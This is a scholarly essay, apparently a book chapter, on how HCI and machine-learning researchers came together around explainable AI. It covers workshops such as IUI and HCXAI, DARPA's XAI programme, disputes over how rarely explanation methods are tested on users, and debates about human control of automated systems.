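People working on a new topic often have no reviewers who understand it and may not know of one another. A workshop is an easy way to bring them together, and it can give the topic a name. *A Chronology of SIGCHI Conferences* (Kumar, Adams and colleagues, 2022) gives several examples. The term "recommender systems" comes from a 1996 workshop at Berkeley, and by 2007 the subject had its own conference, whose first meeting 125 people attended. A request to run a workshop at IUI led Julie Adams to start discussions about an annual conference on human-robot interaction, which began in 2006. Andrew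 Duchowski could not get into a closed workshop on eye tracking at CHI in 1999, so he asked its organiser for the list of attendees, and the two helped to start a conference the following year.

These are the success stories, and a history of conferences leaves out workshops that met only once. The CHI 2026 programme listed at least 40 workshops, far more than could become conferences.

### Intelligent User Interfaces

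IUI also began as a workshop. According to ACM IUI's *History*, researchers met in Monterey, California, in March 1988 to discuss "Architectures for Intelligent Interfaces". Three years later, the organisers, Joe Sullivan and Sherman Tyler, published a book based on the papers. Bill Hefley and Dianne Murray ran a second workshop in Orlando in 1993, which many people now count as the first IUI. Angel Puerta and Ernest Edmonds made it an annual conference from 1997 because researchers had no established place to publish this kind of work. Puerta and Edmonds wanted it to be highly selective from the start.

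The conference's page in the archive of SIGCHI, the main HCI society, is titled *IUI* and has figures that show how the conference grew. The 2026 figures come from two announcements by Papadopoulos, a local organiser, and a report published after the event by ACM IUI (2026). The announcements are *The Annual ACM Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces (IUI 2026)* (Papadopoulos, 2025) and a call for participation with the same title (Papadopoulos, 2026).

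| Meeting | Papers submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998, San Francisco | 57 | 20 | 35% | 145 |
| 2018, Tokyo | 297 | 68 | 23% | 356 |
| 2026, Limassol | 561 | 114 | 20% | 330 |

Submissions to ACM IUI nearly doubled between 2018 and 2026, but attendance fell slightly. The 2026 meeting may have been unusual, since it moved from March to July and from Paphos to Limassol. Acceptance rates are only roughly comparable, because some official figures count only long papers. IUI is much smaller than CHI, which accepted 1,702 of 6,730 papers in 2026, about 15 times as many as IUI.

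The conference's subject is less clear. In *What is "Intelligent" in Intelligent User Interfaces?* (2020), Völkel, Schneegass and colleagues searched all 1,111 of the conference's full and short papers from 1993 to 2019 for "intelligent" and related words. Only 504 of the papers used it. The researchers read each sentence containing the word and recorded what the authors called intelligent, how else they described it and what it did.

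Authors applied the word "intelligent" to 522 different things, most of them only once. They most often described these things as autonomous, adaptive or interactive, and the action they most often attributed to an intelligent system was helping its user. Very few authors defined the term. Völkel and colleagues concluded that the community shared a loose idea of intelligence based on automation, adaptation and interaction. That idea may be clearer than they found, because their method could miss a definition in a neighbouring sentence and did not count "smart" or "AI".

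Authors also tended to describe agents and assistants as autonomous, and interfaces and systems as adaptive or interactive. This reflected an old argument. Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes had debated much the same choice at IUI in 1997, and the conference went on to publish both kinds of work. Maes returned in 2026 to give a keynote on designing AI for human flourishing.

People from 33 countries attended that year's meeting, which had 113 paper presentations and eight workshops. About three quarters of attendees (245) went to at least one workshop or tutorial. *Trust Building with Explanation Interfaces*, a 2006 paper by Pearl Pu and Li Chen, won the conference's award for lasting influence. It was published a decade before most of the explanation algorithms.

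The same community's journal, *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* (TiiS), started in 2011. Its first issue included the study in which people corrected a naive Bayes classifier by dragging bars. Longer versions of the best IUI papers can appear in the journal, and several workshops have used it for special issues.

### Two workshops in 2016

By 2016 both fields were holding workshops on people and machine learning. One, "Human-Centered Machine Learning", took place at CHI that May. Its 14 organisers came mostly from HCI and music technology, and included Marco Gillies, Rebecca Fiebrink, Saleema Amershi and Todd Kulesza. They wanted to discuss what people already do in machine learning systems, how to evaluate such systems with people, and whether a human-centred approach conflicts with the assumptions of learning theory. They planned four panels of three or four speakers,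 with ten-minute talks and plenty of time for debate.

The workshop's organisers expected an audience with "a bias toward HCI researchers", so they hoped to hold a second workshop at a machine learning conference such as NIPS (now NeurIPS). They also thought the two fields would be hard to combine, because the messy observations that HCI researchers work with are hard to represent in the mathematics of machine learning.

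The other workshop, on human interpretability in machine learning, took place a month later at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Three machine learning researchers, Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney, organised it. Zachary Lipton presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* there, and Kim later wrote the proposal for three levels of evaluation with Finale Doshi-Velez. So machine learning researchers also complained that explanations were not being tested on people.

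The CHI workshop led to a 2018 special issue of TiiS with nine papers. In *Introduction to the Special Issue on Human-Centered Machine Learning*, the editors, Fiebrink and Gillies, asked whether the new area should develop its own method or keep borrowing from both fields, and left the question open.

Some of the papers show what each field could add. Kim and Pardo built a system for finding sounds in long recordings. Its users wanted to finish labelling one recording, not train a model for later use, so the system showed them the clips most likely to contain the sound. A standard active learning algorithm would have asked them about the clips it was least sure of. Users finished about twice as fast as people working by hand. Morrison and others worked with clinicians who assess movement in multiple sclerosis. Showing the clinicians how the algorithm reached its score was not enough to support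 their decisions. It also helped to show them how good the data were and how the measurements related to one another.

### DARPA pays for both halves

Unlike a workshop, a funder can require people from two fields to work together as a condition of funding. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA planned its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented at a briefing for bidders in August 2016, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), divided the work into explainable models, explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation.

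*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how eleven teams each had to build a model that was easier to explain and an interface to explain it. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation and advised the others on evaluation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, by William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations in the 1970s, describes a related group that presented psychological models of explanation to the AI researchers.

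The programme's intended users were people who depend on an AI system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to follow up, or an operator sending an autonomous vehicle on a mission. At most companies, by contrast, explanations mainly served the companies' own engineers.

The teams could make a model explainable by changing how a neural network learned so that it used features people would recognise, by choosing a type of model with a more readable structure, or by experimenting on a finished black box, as LIME does. For example, a team led by Charles River Analytics tested how a network's behaviour changed when a concept was present or absent, built a causal model from the results and turned it into a story for the user. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished explanations that ignore the listener from those chosen using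 a model of the listener's beliefs.

DARPA planned for researchers to ask users whether an explanation was clear and useful, test whether they could predict what the system would do, measure how well they did the task, and check whether they trusted the system when they should. It marked letting users correct the system's errors as "extra credit". In that respect the programme was narrower than explanatory debugging, whose purpose was to let users make such corrections.

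The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, gave the teams a template with four conditions:

- an ordinary, unexplainable system of the best current kind
- the new system with its explanations switched off
- the new system with only some of its explanations
- the new system with all of them

This design can separate the effect of explanations from the effect of switching to a more explainable model, which a simpler experiment would mix up. In a hypothetical example, people get 70 per cent of a task right with the ordinary system, 66 per cent with the new system and no explanations, and 74 per cent with the new system and full explanations. The explanations raise accuracy by 8 points, but the new model lowers it by 4, so the net gain is 4 points. A comparison without the ordinary system would show only the 8-point gain, making the new system look twice as useful as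 it was.

In the first phase, however, each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiment, so nobody could use the scores to rank the methods. The template also had no placebic explanations, which contain no real information, so a gain in trust could have come from receiving an explanation, whatever its content.

The experiments were large for this field, with 12,700 participants in total, 10,800 of them unsupervised, according to slides published by the National Academies. The lessons listed in the slides include that users prefer systems that explain their decisions, and that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them. The second lesson matches the maze experiments, where explanations helped only on the largest mazes. Users' preference is weaker evidence that explanations are useful, since people in other studies also liked explanations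 that did not help them make better decisions.

The slides also report work at Berkeley on advice, where people explain things to the system instead of the other way round. A person gave a self-driving system rules in words, and it changed its behaviour. This made the driving safer and raised trust more than explanations alone did.

No single kind of explanation was best in every case. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), from the Charles River team, concluded that explanations have to be closely tailored to the situation. In its work for the programme, Margaret Burnett's group at Oregon State, which had developed EluciDebug, compared four combinations of two kinds of explanation and found that none was clearly best. The most reusable results may be the measures and the software, some of which is available through a public toolkit, XAITK.

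### Explanation gets its own meetings

DARPA's funding also helped draw researchers to the workshops. In *ExSS 2018*, Lim, Smith and Stumpf (2018) wrote that the agency's call had partly stimulated research on explanation. Their Workshop on Explainable Smart Systems took place at IUI in Tokyo in March 2018, with David Gunning as the keynote speaker. Brian Lim had run the early experiments on "why" and "why not" explanations, and Simone Stumpf had worked on explanatory debugging. The organisers asked what an explanation should look like, when a system should give one, and whether explanations could "hurt" the user experience.

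The workshop accepted 15 papers. Four were about extracting explainable information from a model, and most of the others were about designing explanations and how people react to them. One paper, on smart heating, proposed explanations to discourage people from adjusting settings the system had already optimised. This is nearly the opposite of Bellotti and Edwards's thermostat, whose visible setting let people take control. In the afternoon, small groups designed explanations or studies for real systems that companies had brought.

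An Australian workshop that December had organisers from an AI laboratory and an interaction design laboratory at the University of Melbourne. One of its papers, in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, compared letting people choose which parts of an agent's reasoning to see with having them go through every part in a fixed order. People who could choose did equally well with less effort and trusted the agent more.

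Visualisation researchers started their own series, the Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability (VISxAI), in 2018. It meets at IEEE VIS, the main visualisation conference, and its founders included Hendrik Strobelt, who had led the work on LSTMVis. The workshop mainly invites interactive articles that explain how an AI technique works, rather than ordinary papers. This gave authors a place for the kind of article Distill published, without requiring volunteer editors to spend weeks on each one.

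A third community formed around fairness. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at NIPS in 2014. By 2018 it had become a separate conference, now called FAccT, which also attracts lawyers and social scientists. Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors presented model cards there in 2019, and Bhatt and colleagues presented their interviews about how companies use explanations in 2020. FAccT is the clearest example of a machine learning workshop becoming a venue where HCI researchers regularly publish.

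### From classifiers to agents

The longest-running series on explanation at CHI is the workshop on human-centred explainable AI (HCXAI), which Upol Ehsan and others have organised every year since 2021. Its themes follow the changes in AI itself:

| Year | Main concern |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Moving beyond algorithms to the people who need explanations |
| 2022 | Explanations that mislead, including deliberate manipulation |
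| 2023 | Designs that resist such manipulation, and who is accountable |
| 2024 | Whether "opening the black box" is realistic for large language models |
| 2025 | Citizens' participation, tests of language models, false explanations and audits |
| 2026 | Agents that plan and act |

The first workshops could assume that a model produced one output, such as a loan decision, and that a person wanted to know the reason for it. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)* (2024) questioned that assumption for language models. In *New Frontiers of Human-centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, Ehsan, Watkins and colleagues (2025) added the problem of explanations that are themselves invented. By 2026 the workshop organisers were asking how to explain a whole chain of actions.

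The first two HCXAI workshops had more than 220 participants in total, from over 18 countries, and received more than 110 submissions. The organisers held them online, partly so that people who could not afford travel or get a visa could take part. They also published a special issue of ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems. In 2023 they considered starting their own conference, as the fairness researchers had done, but HCXAI was still a CHI workshop in 2026.

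The 2022 theme now has its own workshop, MIRAGE, which Stumpf and Ehsan organised with researchers from IBM and Nokia Bell Labs for IUI 2026. The workshop is about misleading explanations. Papadopoulos describes it as separating dark patterns, such as an empty explanation added on purpose to raise trust, from pitfalls, in which an honest explanation still misleads people. Whether explanations could do harm had been one of the topics at Stumpf's first workshop eight years earlier.

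### Who turns up

Conferences publish how many people attended and from how many countries, but rarely which fields those people work in. The best available evidence of whether the meetings brought the fields together is therefore who organises them and who publishes at them.

Researchers have mostly published in the field that specialises in their method. Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP at NIPS in 2017, and Adebayo and colleagues presented their tests of saliency maps there the next year. The experiments showing that data scientists misread charts, and that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, appeared at CHI. This split fits the literature map by Abdul and colleagues, in which research on interpretable machine learning had few links to HCI. As a result, a machine learning researcher who follows only NeurIPS and ICML could easily use an explanation method for years without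 seeing the evidence on how people misread it.

Machine learning researchers take part in workshops at HCI conferences. LIME's developers brought their method to the 2016 CHI workshop, whose organisers had expected mostly HCI people. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, helped organise HCXAI from 2021 to 2023, and Hal Daumé, who works on language processing, joined the organisers in 2022. The organisers planned to advertise the 2023 workshop on the mailing lists of NeurIPS and AAAI, a large AI conference, as well as those of CHI and IUI. At IUI 2026, the organisers of a workshop on agents that operate a computer for their user included people from IBM Research and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

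But most of these people already study how humans use AI, so their presence does not show that the workshops reach researchers who only build models. Those researchers have little reason to come, since a short paper at a CHI workshop probably counts for less in their field than a full paper at NeurIPS. AI agents may change this, because a developer whose agent deletes the wrong files has an immediate reason to care how people supervise it. Organisers could ask people at registration which field they work in and publish the answers, which would show whether researchers who only build models attend.

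## Disputes over evidence, audience and control

HCI researchers have complained for years that people who invent explanation methods seldom test them on users. Published estimates of the share of papers that include user studies range from under 1 per cent to about 20 per cent, depending on which papers are counted.

### Counting the user studies

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give the lowest estimate, 0.7 per cent, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large research database, for terms like "explainable AI" and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also had a word like "human" or "user" just before one like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, 109 had not and 16 were off topic. The estimate is 128 divided by 18,254.

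The second search left out "user study" and "participants", which are very common terms in this kind of work, and it could not find user studies that the abstracts didn't mention. Nobody read the other 18,000 papers, so the estimate counts them all as having tested nothing on people. The true number is almost certainly higher than 128. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, had already found 220 papers with user studies published by July 2022. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607.

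If all 607 papers were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3 per cent, almost five times the published 0.7 per cent. Suh and colleagues argued that even a tenfold error would raise the published figure only to 7 per cent. A share of 3.3 per cent is within that margin, but the 607 may not be a complete count either. Reading a random 300 of the 18,254 would give a much better estimate. The sample should contain about two user studies if the true rate is 0.7 per cent, and about 33 if it is 11 per cent.

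The figure of 11 per cent comes from *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which examined 617 papers on explanation from six meetings of the machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, including whether its authors claimed to have run a user study. The researchers checked 25 randomly chosen answers and agreed with 88 per cent of them. Probably only one or two of those answers concerned user studies, so the 11 per cent is approximate. The same method gave 19 per cent for a 2025 computer vision conference and 20 per cent for one on language processing.

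Nauta, Trienes and colleagues reviewed papers by hand for *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), counting only those that introduced an explanation method. Of these, about one in five had tested the method with users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing.

| Count | Papers in the denominator | How the researchers found user studies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
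| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI or similar terms, from many fields | Keyword search, then reading 253 | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 mainly about explanation, from three machine learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from 12 AI and data conferences, 2014–2020 | Reading all 312 | About 20% |

The count by Nauta and colleagues is the best evidence for the original complaint, because it covers only new methods and is based on people reading every paper. It supports the claim that most new methods from AI conferences appeared without a user study, as Miller's much smaller count had suggested in 2017. The 0.7 per cent figure supports the weaker claim that few abstracts in a very broad literature mention testing on people in those particular words. The difference between 20 and 11 per cent does not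 show a decline, because the conferences and the ways of counting differ. None of the three counts focuses on HCI conferences, where user studies are more common.

A count of papers also doesn't show how many methods have been tested, because other researchers may test a method years after its developers publish it, as Kaur and colleagues did with SHAP charts. Many of the untested methods may have no users.

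### Flaws in the studies themselves

More user studies would not help much if they were badly designed. Of the 220 that Peters and Carman reviewed, 88.2 per cent gave no reason for their number of participants. Researchers can choose that number with a power analysis, which estimates how many people they need to detect a difference of a given size. For two groups, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, a rough formula is:

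people per group = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 64 people per group, and detecting one of 0.2 takes about 400. With ten per group, as in the nutrition app experiment, researchers can reliably detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Many experiments in this field find no significant benefit from explanations, but small studies can easily miss a real one.

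Peters and Carman also found that 68.2 per cent of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. Under their strict test, one broad sentence was enough, and the present tense in "users prefer" made a claim broad where "users preferred" did not, so some authors may just have been following a habit of scientific writing. A more serious problem is that 107 of the 152 studies aimed only at lay users gave no sign that the researchers had asked about participants' technical background. People who already know what a saliency map is may respond to one quite differently from people who don't.

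Nationality and culture may matter too. Peters and Carman reviewed more than 200 user studies for *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) and found that most had sampled only Western populations but drew conclusions about people in general. They cite psychological research showing that people in Western and non-Western countries often explain things differently. Little is known about whether these differences affect how well particular AI explanations work.

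Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers they reviewed lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline or placebo explanations. The participants and tasks also had little in common with real users and real work. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) consider it inadequate to compare an explanation only with no explanation, because they expect any explanation to look better than none.

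Suh and colleagues' figure of 0.7 per cent includes some even weaker user studies. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. In others, the researchers only asked participants whether an output was explainable, or compared their own explanation with one full of grammatical mistakes.

AI researchers adopted user studies before agreeing on how to run them. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that this has produced confusing results that are hard to compare. Conferences do little to enforce standards. CHI and NeurIPS encourage authors to share materials or code but do not require it, according to the rules Collins quotes in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*.

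### The case for testing without people

Researchers most often skip user studies because of the time and resources they require. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), machine learning researchers describe two projects with specialists, one on detecting fraud in online shopping and one on matching papers with reviewers. The studies took a lot of time. Popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance in them, which is a reason to run such studies. But researchers can't run one for every version of a method, since small changes in its settings can produce thousands of different explanations.

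Machine learning researchers also have a more principled reason to test explanations without people: people are poor judges of faithfulness. For example, the "wolf" classifier really detected snow, but an unfaithful explanation that highlights the wolf looks better than a faithful one. Nauta and colleagues therefore distinguish correctness, or how well an explanation matches the model, from coherence, or how well it matches what people already believe. Researchers can test correctness without people, for instance by removing the features an explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes.

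This is a good argument against using people's ratings to measure faithfulness, but it does not show that a faithful explanation helps anyone. In the maze experiments, the highlighted line and the written directions described the same path, but only the line reduced overreliance. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram but adds nothing to the diagnosis if the radiologist has already found the lesion. They add that the automatic tests measure different things, so a method can pass one test of faithfulness and fail another.

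Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a drug sold without clinical trials. The comparison partly supports their opponents, because drug companies screen compounds in the laboratory and test only the promising ones on people. Researchers could do the same with explanations if they had a good way to screen them.

Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes one, which she developed with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. Researchers first define the decision that the explanation should improve and a rule for scoring it. They then calculate how much information about the individual case could help at all:

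theoretic value = best possible score using the case's features − best possible score without them

Suppose 90 of every 100 loan applicants would repay, so a bank that approves everyone is right 90 times. If perfect use of the applicants' data would raise this only to 92, the task is a poor test of an explanation. A task where perfect use of the data would raise the score from 60 to 90 leaves much more room for an explanation to improve decisions.

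The researchers next collect people's own predictions and calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who already had those predictions would gain from also seeing the features. If the gain is small, people are already using most of the information. The researchers run an experiment only if both values are high, and they compare the improvement they observe with these limits. An experiment that finds no effect is then easier to interpret, because the researchers already know whether an improvement was possible.

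The same framework shows that a Shapley value cannot help a perfectly rational user, because such a user could already extract everything relevant from the case's features. The explanation is useful only because real people can't do this, so how useful it is depends on how they read it. Calculations can rule out experiments that have no chance of succeeding, but researchers still have to run the others.

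Another defence is that some research on models' internals aims at scientific understanding and was never meant for users. Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism. Suh and colleagues also accept the exemption but expect it to cover only a small minority of papers. At the three machine learning conferences, 19 per cent of the papers on explanation were about mechanistic interpretability. Even if all of these deserved the exemption and none included a user study, only about 13 per cent of the remaining papers would have one. The defence is therefore sound for individual papers but does not explain why user studies are so rare.

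### What people who use the methods reported

Suraj Srinivas, who co-wrote the 2026 position paper, helped organise a workshop at NeurIPS 2023 to publicise practical uses of explanation, but few people submitted any. According to Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, the group wondered whether the successes were hidden inside companies or in other academic fields, so they surveyed people who had used the methods.

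Thirty-four people with experience of post-hoc explanation answered. Twenty-four worked at universities and only six in industry, so the survey could not settle what companies were doing. Respondents could choose more than one answer to most questions:

| Answer | People, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Used feature attribution, such as SHAP | 24 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
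| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Ran a user study to check the explanations | 4 |
| Did not check whether the explanations were correct | 8 |
| Did not know how to check their quality | 15 |
| Said the method helped moderately or significantly | 26 |

Most respondents found explanations useful, which is the strongest evidence against the view that the whole field has failed. But people who found them useless may have been less likely to answer. Respondents may also have misunderstood the explanations they found useful, since the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied were enthusiastic about charts they misread.

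Moshkovitz and colleagues separately analysed nine more people who had used only models that are interpretable by design. Seven of the nine said the method had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. This fits Rudin's argument for such models, and Rudin co-wrote the paper. But nine people are too few to establish a difference, and they may have had easier problems.

### Developers, users and people affected

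Researchers who want better evidence still have to decide whose needs to study first. One reason to start with developers is that they can act on what they learn. When a flat line on a chart showed that a feature was not reaching a model, an engineer could fix the fault for everyone. Developers can also learn what a technical explanation means. In *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2025) argue that explanations are statistics that summarise a complicated function, and that people should interpret them as carefully as any other statistic. It is reasonable to expect an engineer to do this, but not someone applying for a loan.

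The case for starting with users and people affected by decisions is that they bear the consequences, and their interests may differ from developers'. A company may want an explanation that makes customers accept a decision, while the customer needs one that shows whether to contest it. In the 2026 survey, 20 of the 34 respondents named enhancing trust as a goal, slightly more than named debugging. Enhancing trust is good for users only if the model is trustworthy. Only three named regulatory compliance, although the law is one of the few ways outsiders can demand an explanation.

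The two groups need different content as well. A developer may want to see every feature that affected an output, including absurd ones, because those reveal faults. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that requires an applicant to be younger is no use to the applicant, however faithful it is. But it would be very useful to a developer checking for age discrimination.

User studies of explanations are often aimed at a different audience from the one that sees explanations in practice. Of the 220 user studies that Peters and Carman reviewed, 69 per cent were aimed only at lay users and 10.5 per cent only at technical experts. Bhatt and colleagues found that companies have shown explanations mainly to their own engineers. Peters and Carman's classification has no separate category for people who are affected by a decision but never use the system, so it is unclear how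 many of the studies included them.

Explanations can also serve purposes other than improving decisions. One reader replied to Hullman that imposing a black box on someone shows a lack of respect, and that an explanation might be owed even if it lowered the score. In the reader's example, a loan officer learns that the AI rejected an applicant whose job was less secure because they were transgender, and approves the loan anyway. A benchmark that measured only repayment could count this as a worse decision. Hullman agreed that a full account of explanation should cover cases where the benchmark leaves out something people value.

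A developer-first approach is therefore reasonable for finding faults, as long as developers have a reason to fix them. It does not meet the needs of people who want to contest a particular decision, because even a well-debugged model makes mistakes.

### Whether capable systems leave people in control

Explanations are more useful to people who can do something about what they learn. Engineers have often assumed that giving a machine more to do leaves a person with less control. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked systems on ten levels, from one in which the person does everything to one in which the computer decides everything and ignores the person. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman, who had argued against agents in the 1997 debate, replaced this single scale with two:

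| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Digital camera |
| Low human control | Clock, music box | Airbag, pacemaker |

Shneiderman argued that designers should usually combine automation with human control, as in a digital camera. The camera sets the focus and exposure in a fraction of a second, while the photographer chooses the subject and the moment, can override the settings and can delete a bad picture. Shneiderman accepted that an airbag has to act too fast for anyone to approve it, and warned against too much of either automation or human control. One of his examples of excessive automation was the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down against the pilots' efforts, and two of the planes crashed.

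The opposing view is that this combination gets harder to achieve as systems become more capable. A camera does one job, and its user can judge the result at a glance, but an AI agent may make hundreds of choices before anyone sees a result. If a user has 30 minutes and needs one minute to consider each choice, they can decide 15 per cent of the choices in a task that involves 200. If a more capable agent takes on a task with 2,000 choices, the user can decide only 1.5 per cent of them in the same time.

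The person may also become worse at the choices that remain. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with the hardest cases while taking away the practice they need to handle them. Xu and Dainoff (2021), in *Enabling human-centered AI*, favour keeping people in charge but acknowledge that HCI lacks an effective way for operators to monitor an autonomous system and quickly take over in an emergency. Where an AI system is already better than the person, experiments suggest that involving the person tends to make the results worse, which gives a company that cares only about accuracy a reason to leave people out.

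The two sides partly mean different things by control. More capable systems do tend to reduce control if it means the share of decisions a person makes, but automation can increase it if it means how reliably the person gets the result they want. A photographer who lets the camera set the exposure makes fewer decisions and probably gets more of the pictures they wanted. This second kind of control requires people to notice an unwanted result and be able to change it. Shneiderman's position is therefore strongest for things like photographs and playlists, which people can easily judge and replace, and weaker for hiring, where an employer may never learn that a rejected candidate would have been excellent.

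An explanation can help a user notice what should change, but the user also needs a way to change it. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that HCI researchers have long treated transparency and control as connected, because explanations without control can frustrate people and control may not work without explanations. Most explanation methods from machine learning do not specify who may change what. A developer could alter the training data, while a doctor might only be allowed to forbid unsafe outputs. The methods for making changes also have technical limits. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite experiments in which steering a language model with sparse autoencoder features worked less well than simpler techniques.

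### Speed, novelty and company models

Some of these disagreements persist because the two fields reward different work. AI researchers complained in *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) that their field's publishing culture discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such papers contain no new method. The 2026 count is consistent with this, since 77 per cent of the papers at the three machine learning conferences proposed a new method.

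Machine learning researchers can reply that novelty has served them well. Deep learning methods often worked before there was a theory of why, and the same could happen with explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues doubt this, because researchers could see deep learning improve on shared benchmarks, while explanation has no equally clear sign of progress. They want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

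AI researchers also publish faster than HCI researchers. Many post preprints as soon as they finish a paper, so a method can reach users long before anyone has tested it on people. HCI researchers have to design a study, recruit participants and analyse the results, and by then the model may be out of date. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, the study of people struggling to instruct GPT-3, appeared in 2023, when millions were already using ChatGPT. But findings about people can outlast the model. Bansal and colleagues found in 2020 that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers from a classifier, and Kim and colleagues found much the same with a chatbot in 2025.

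HCI researchers' work on language models also depends heavily on companies. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (Pang, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 153 papers on language models from the CHI conferences of 2020 to 2024, with two from 2020 and 115 from 2024. The researchers overwhelmingly studied closed models, which only the company that owns them can inspect, and often worried about whether their results were valid and reproducible. If the company changes or withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly.

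A good reason to accept this dependence is that researchers who want to know how people use ChatGPT have to study ChatGPT. The dependence is harder to justify when the model is just a component of a prototype, because an open model could often be used instead, and other researchers could keep a copy of it. Pang and colleagues also found papers that used language models in place of human participants. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, but a simulated participant can reveal that a chart is misleading only if it misreads the chart as a person would.

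The number of papers makes careful review harder. *Insights into the Papers Track Post-PC Meeting Outcomes* (Mayer and Freeman, 2026) reports that reviewers invited revisions to 2,603 of CHI's 6,730 submissions for 2026, then reviewed the new versions. A revised paper typically has four reviewers, so the second round alone took roughly 10,000 recommendations. *What Happens When CHI Reaches 30,000 Submissions in 2030?* (Schöning, 2026) raises the prospect of a "tsunami" of papers written faster with AI. Submissions would have to grow by about 45 per cent a year from the 2026 figure to reach 30,000 by 2030.

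The CHI committee for computational interaction, which handled the conference's most technical work, had the lowest acceptance rate. It accepted 15.8 per cent of its submissions, compared with 25.3 per cent overall and 30.1 per cent for quantitative studies of people. The committee also rejected the largest share of papers before review, so the low rate may reflect submissions that were weaker or less suited to the conference, rather than HCI reviewers undervaluing algorithms.

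Xu and Dainoff made nine recommendations for closer work between the fields:

1. Share a design philosophy that starts from people's needs.
2. Combine methods, for example by adding user testing to AI development.
3. Work together on making AI systems easy and natural to use.
4. Use AI to improve HCI research and design.
5. Design ethical AI together.
6. Learn the basics of each other's fields.
7. Train students in both, for instance through joint degree programmes.
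8. Run more joint research and development projects.
9. Build organisations whose managers, processes and standards support this work.

Xu and Dainoff reported that HCI professionals often join AI projects only after others have set the requirements, when their advice is easy to ignore. Combining methods from the start would address this. The fourth recommendation has since become a separate dispute. In the CHI panel *Human-Centred AI or AI-Enabled HCI?*, Rogers, Churchill and colleagues (2026) described HCI as facing a crisis over how, what and when to use AI in its own research.

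None of the nine recommendations covers how conferences judge papers or how researchers get access to models. Joint training might produce researchers who can both develop a method and test it properly. But if an AI conference rejects their user study for lacking a new algorithm, and an HCI conference takes months to review it, they have good reason to leave a user study out of their next paper.
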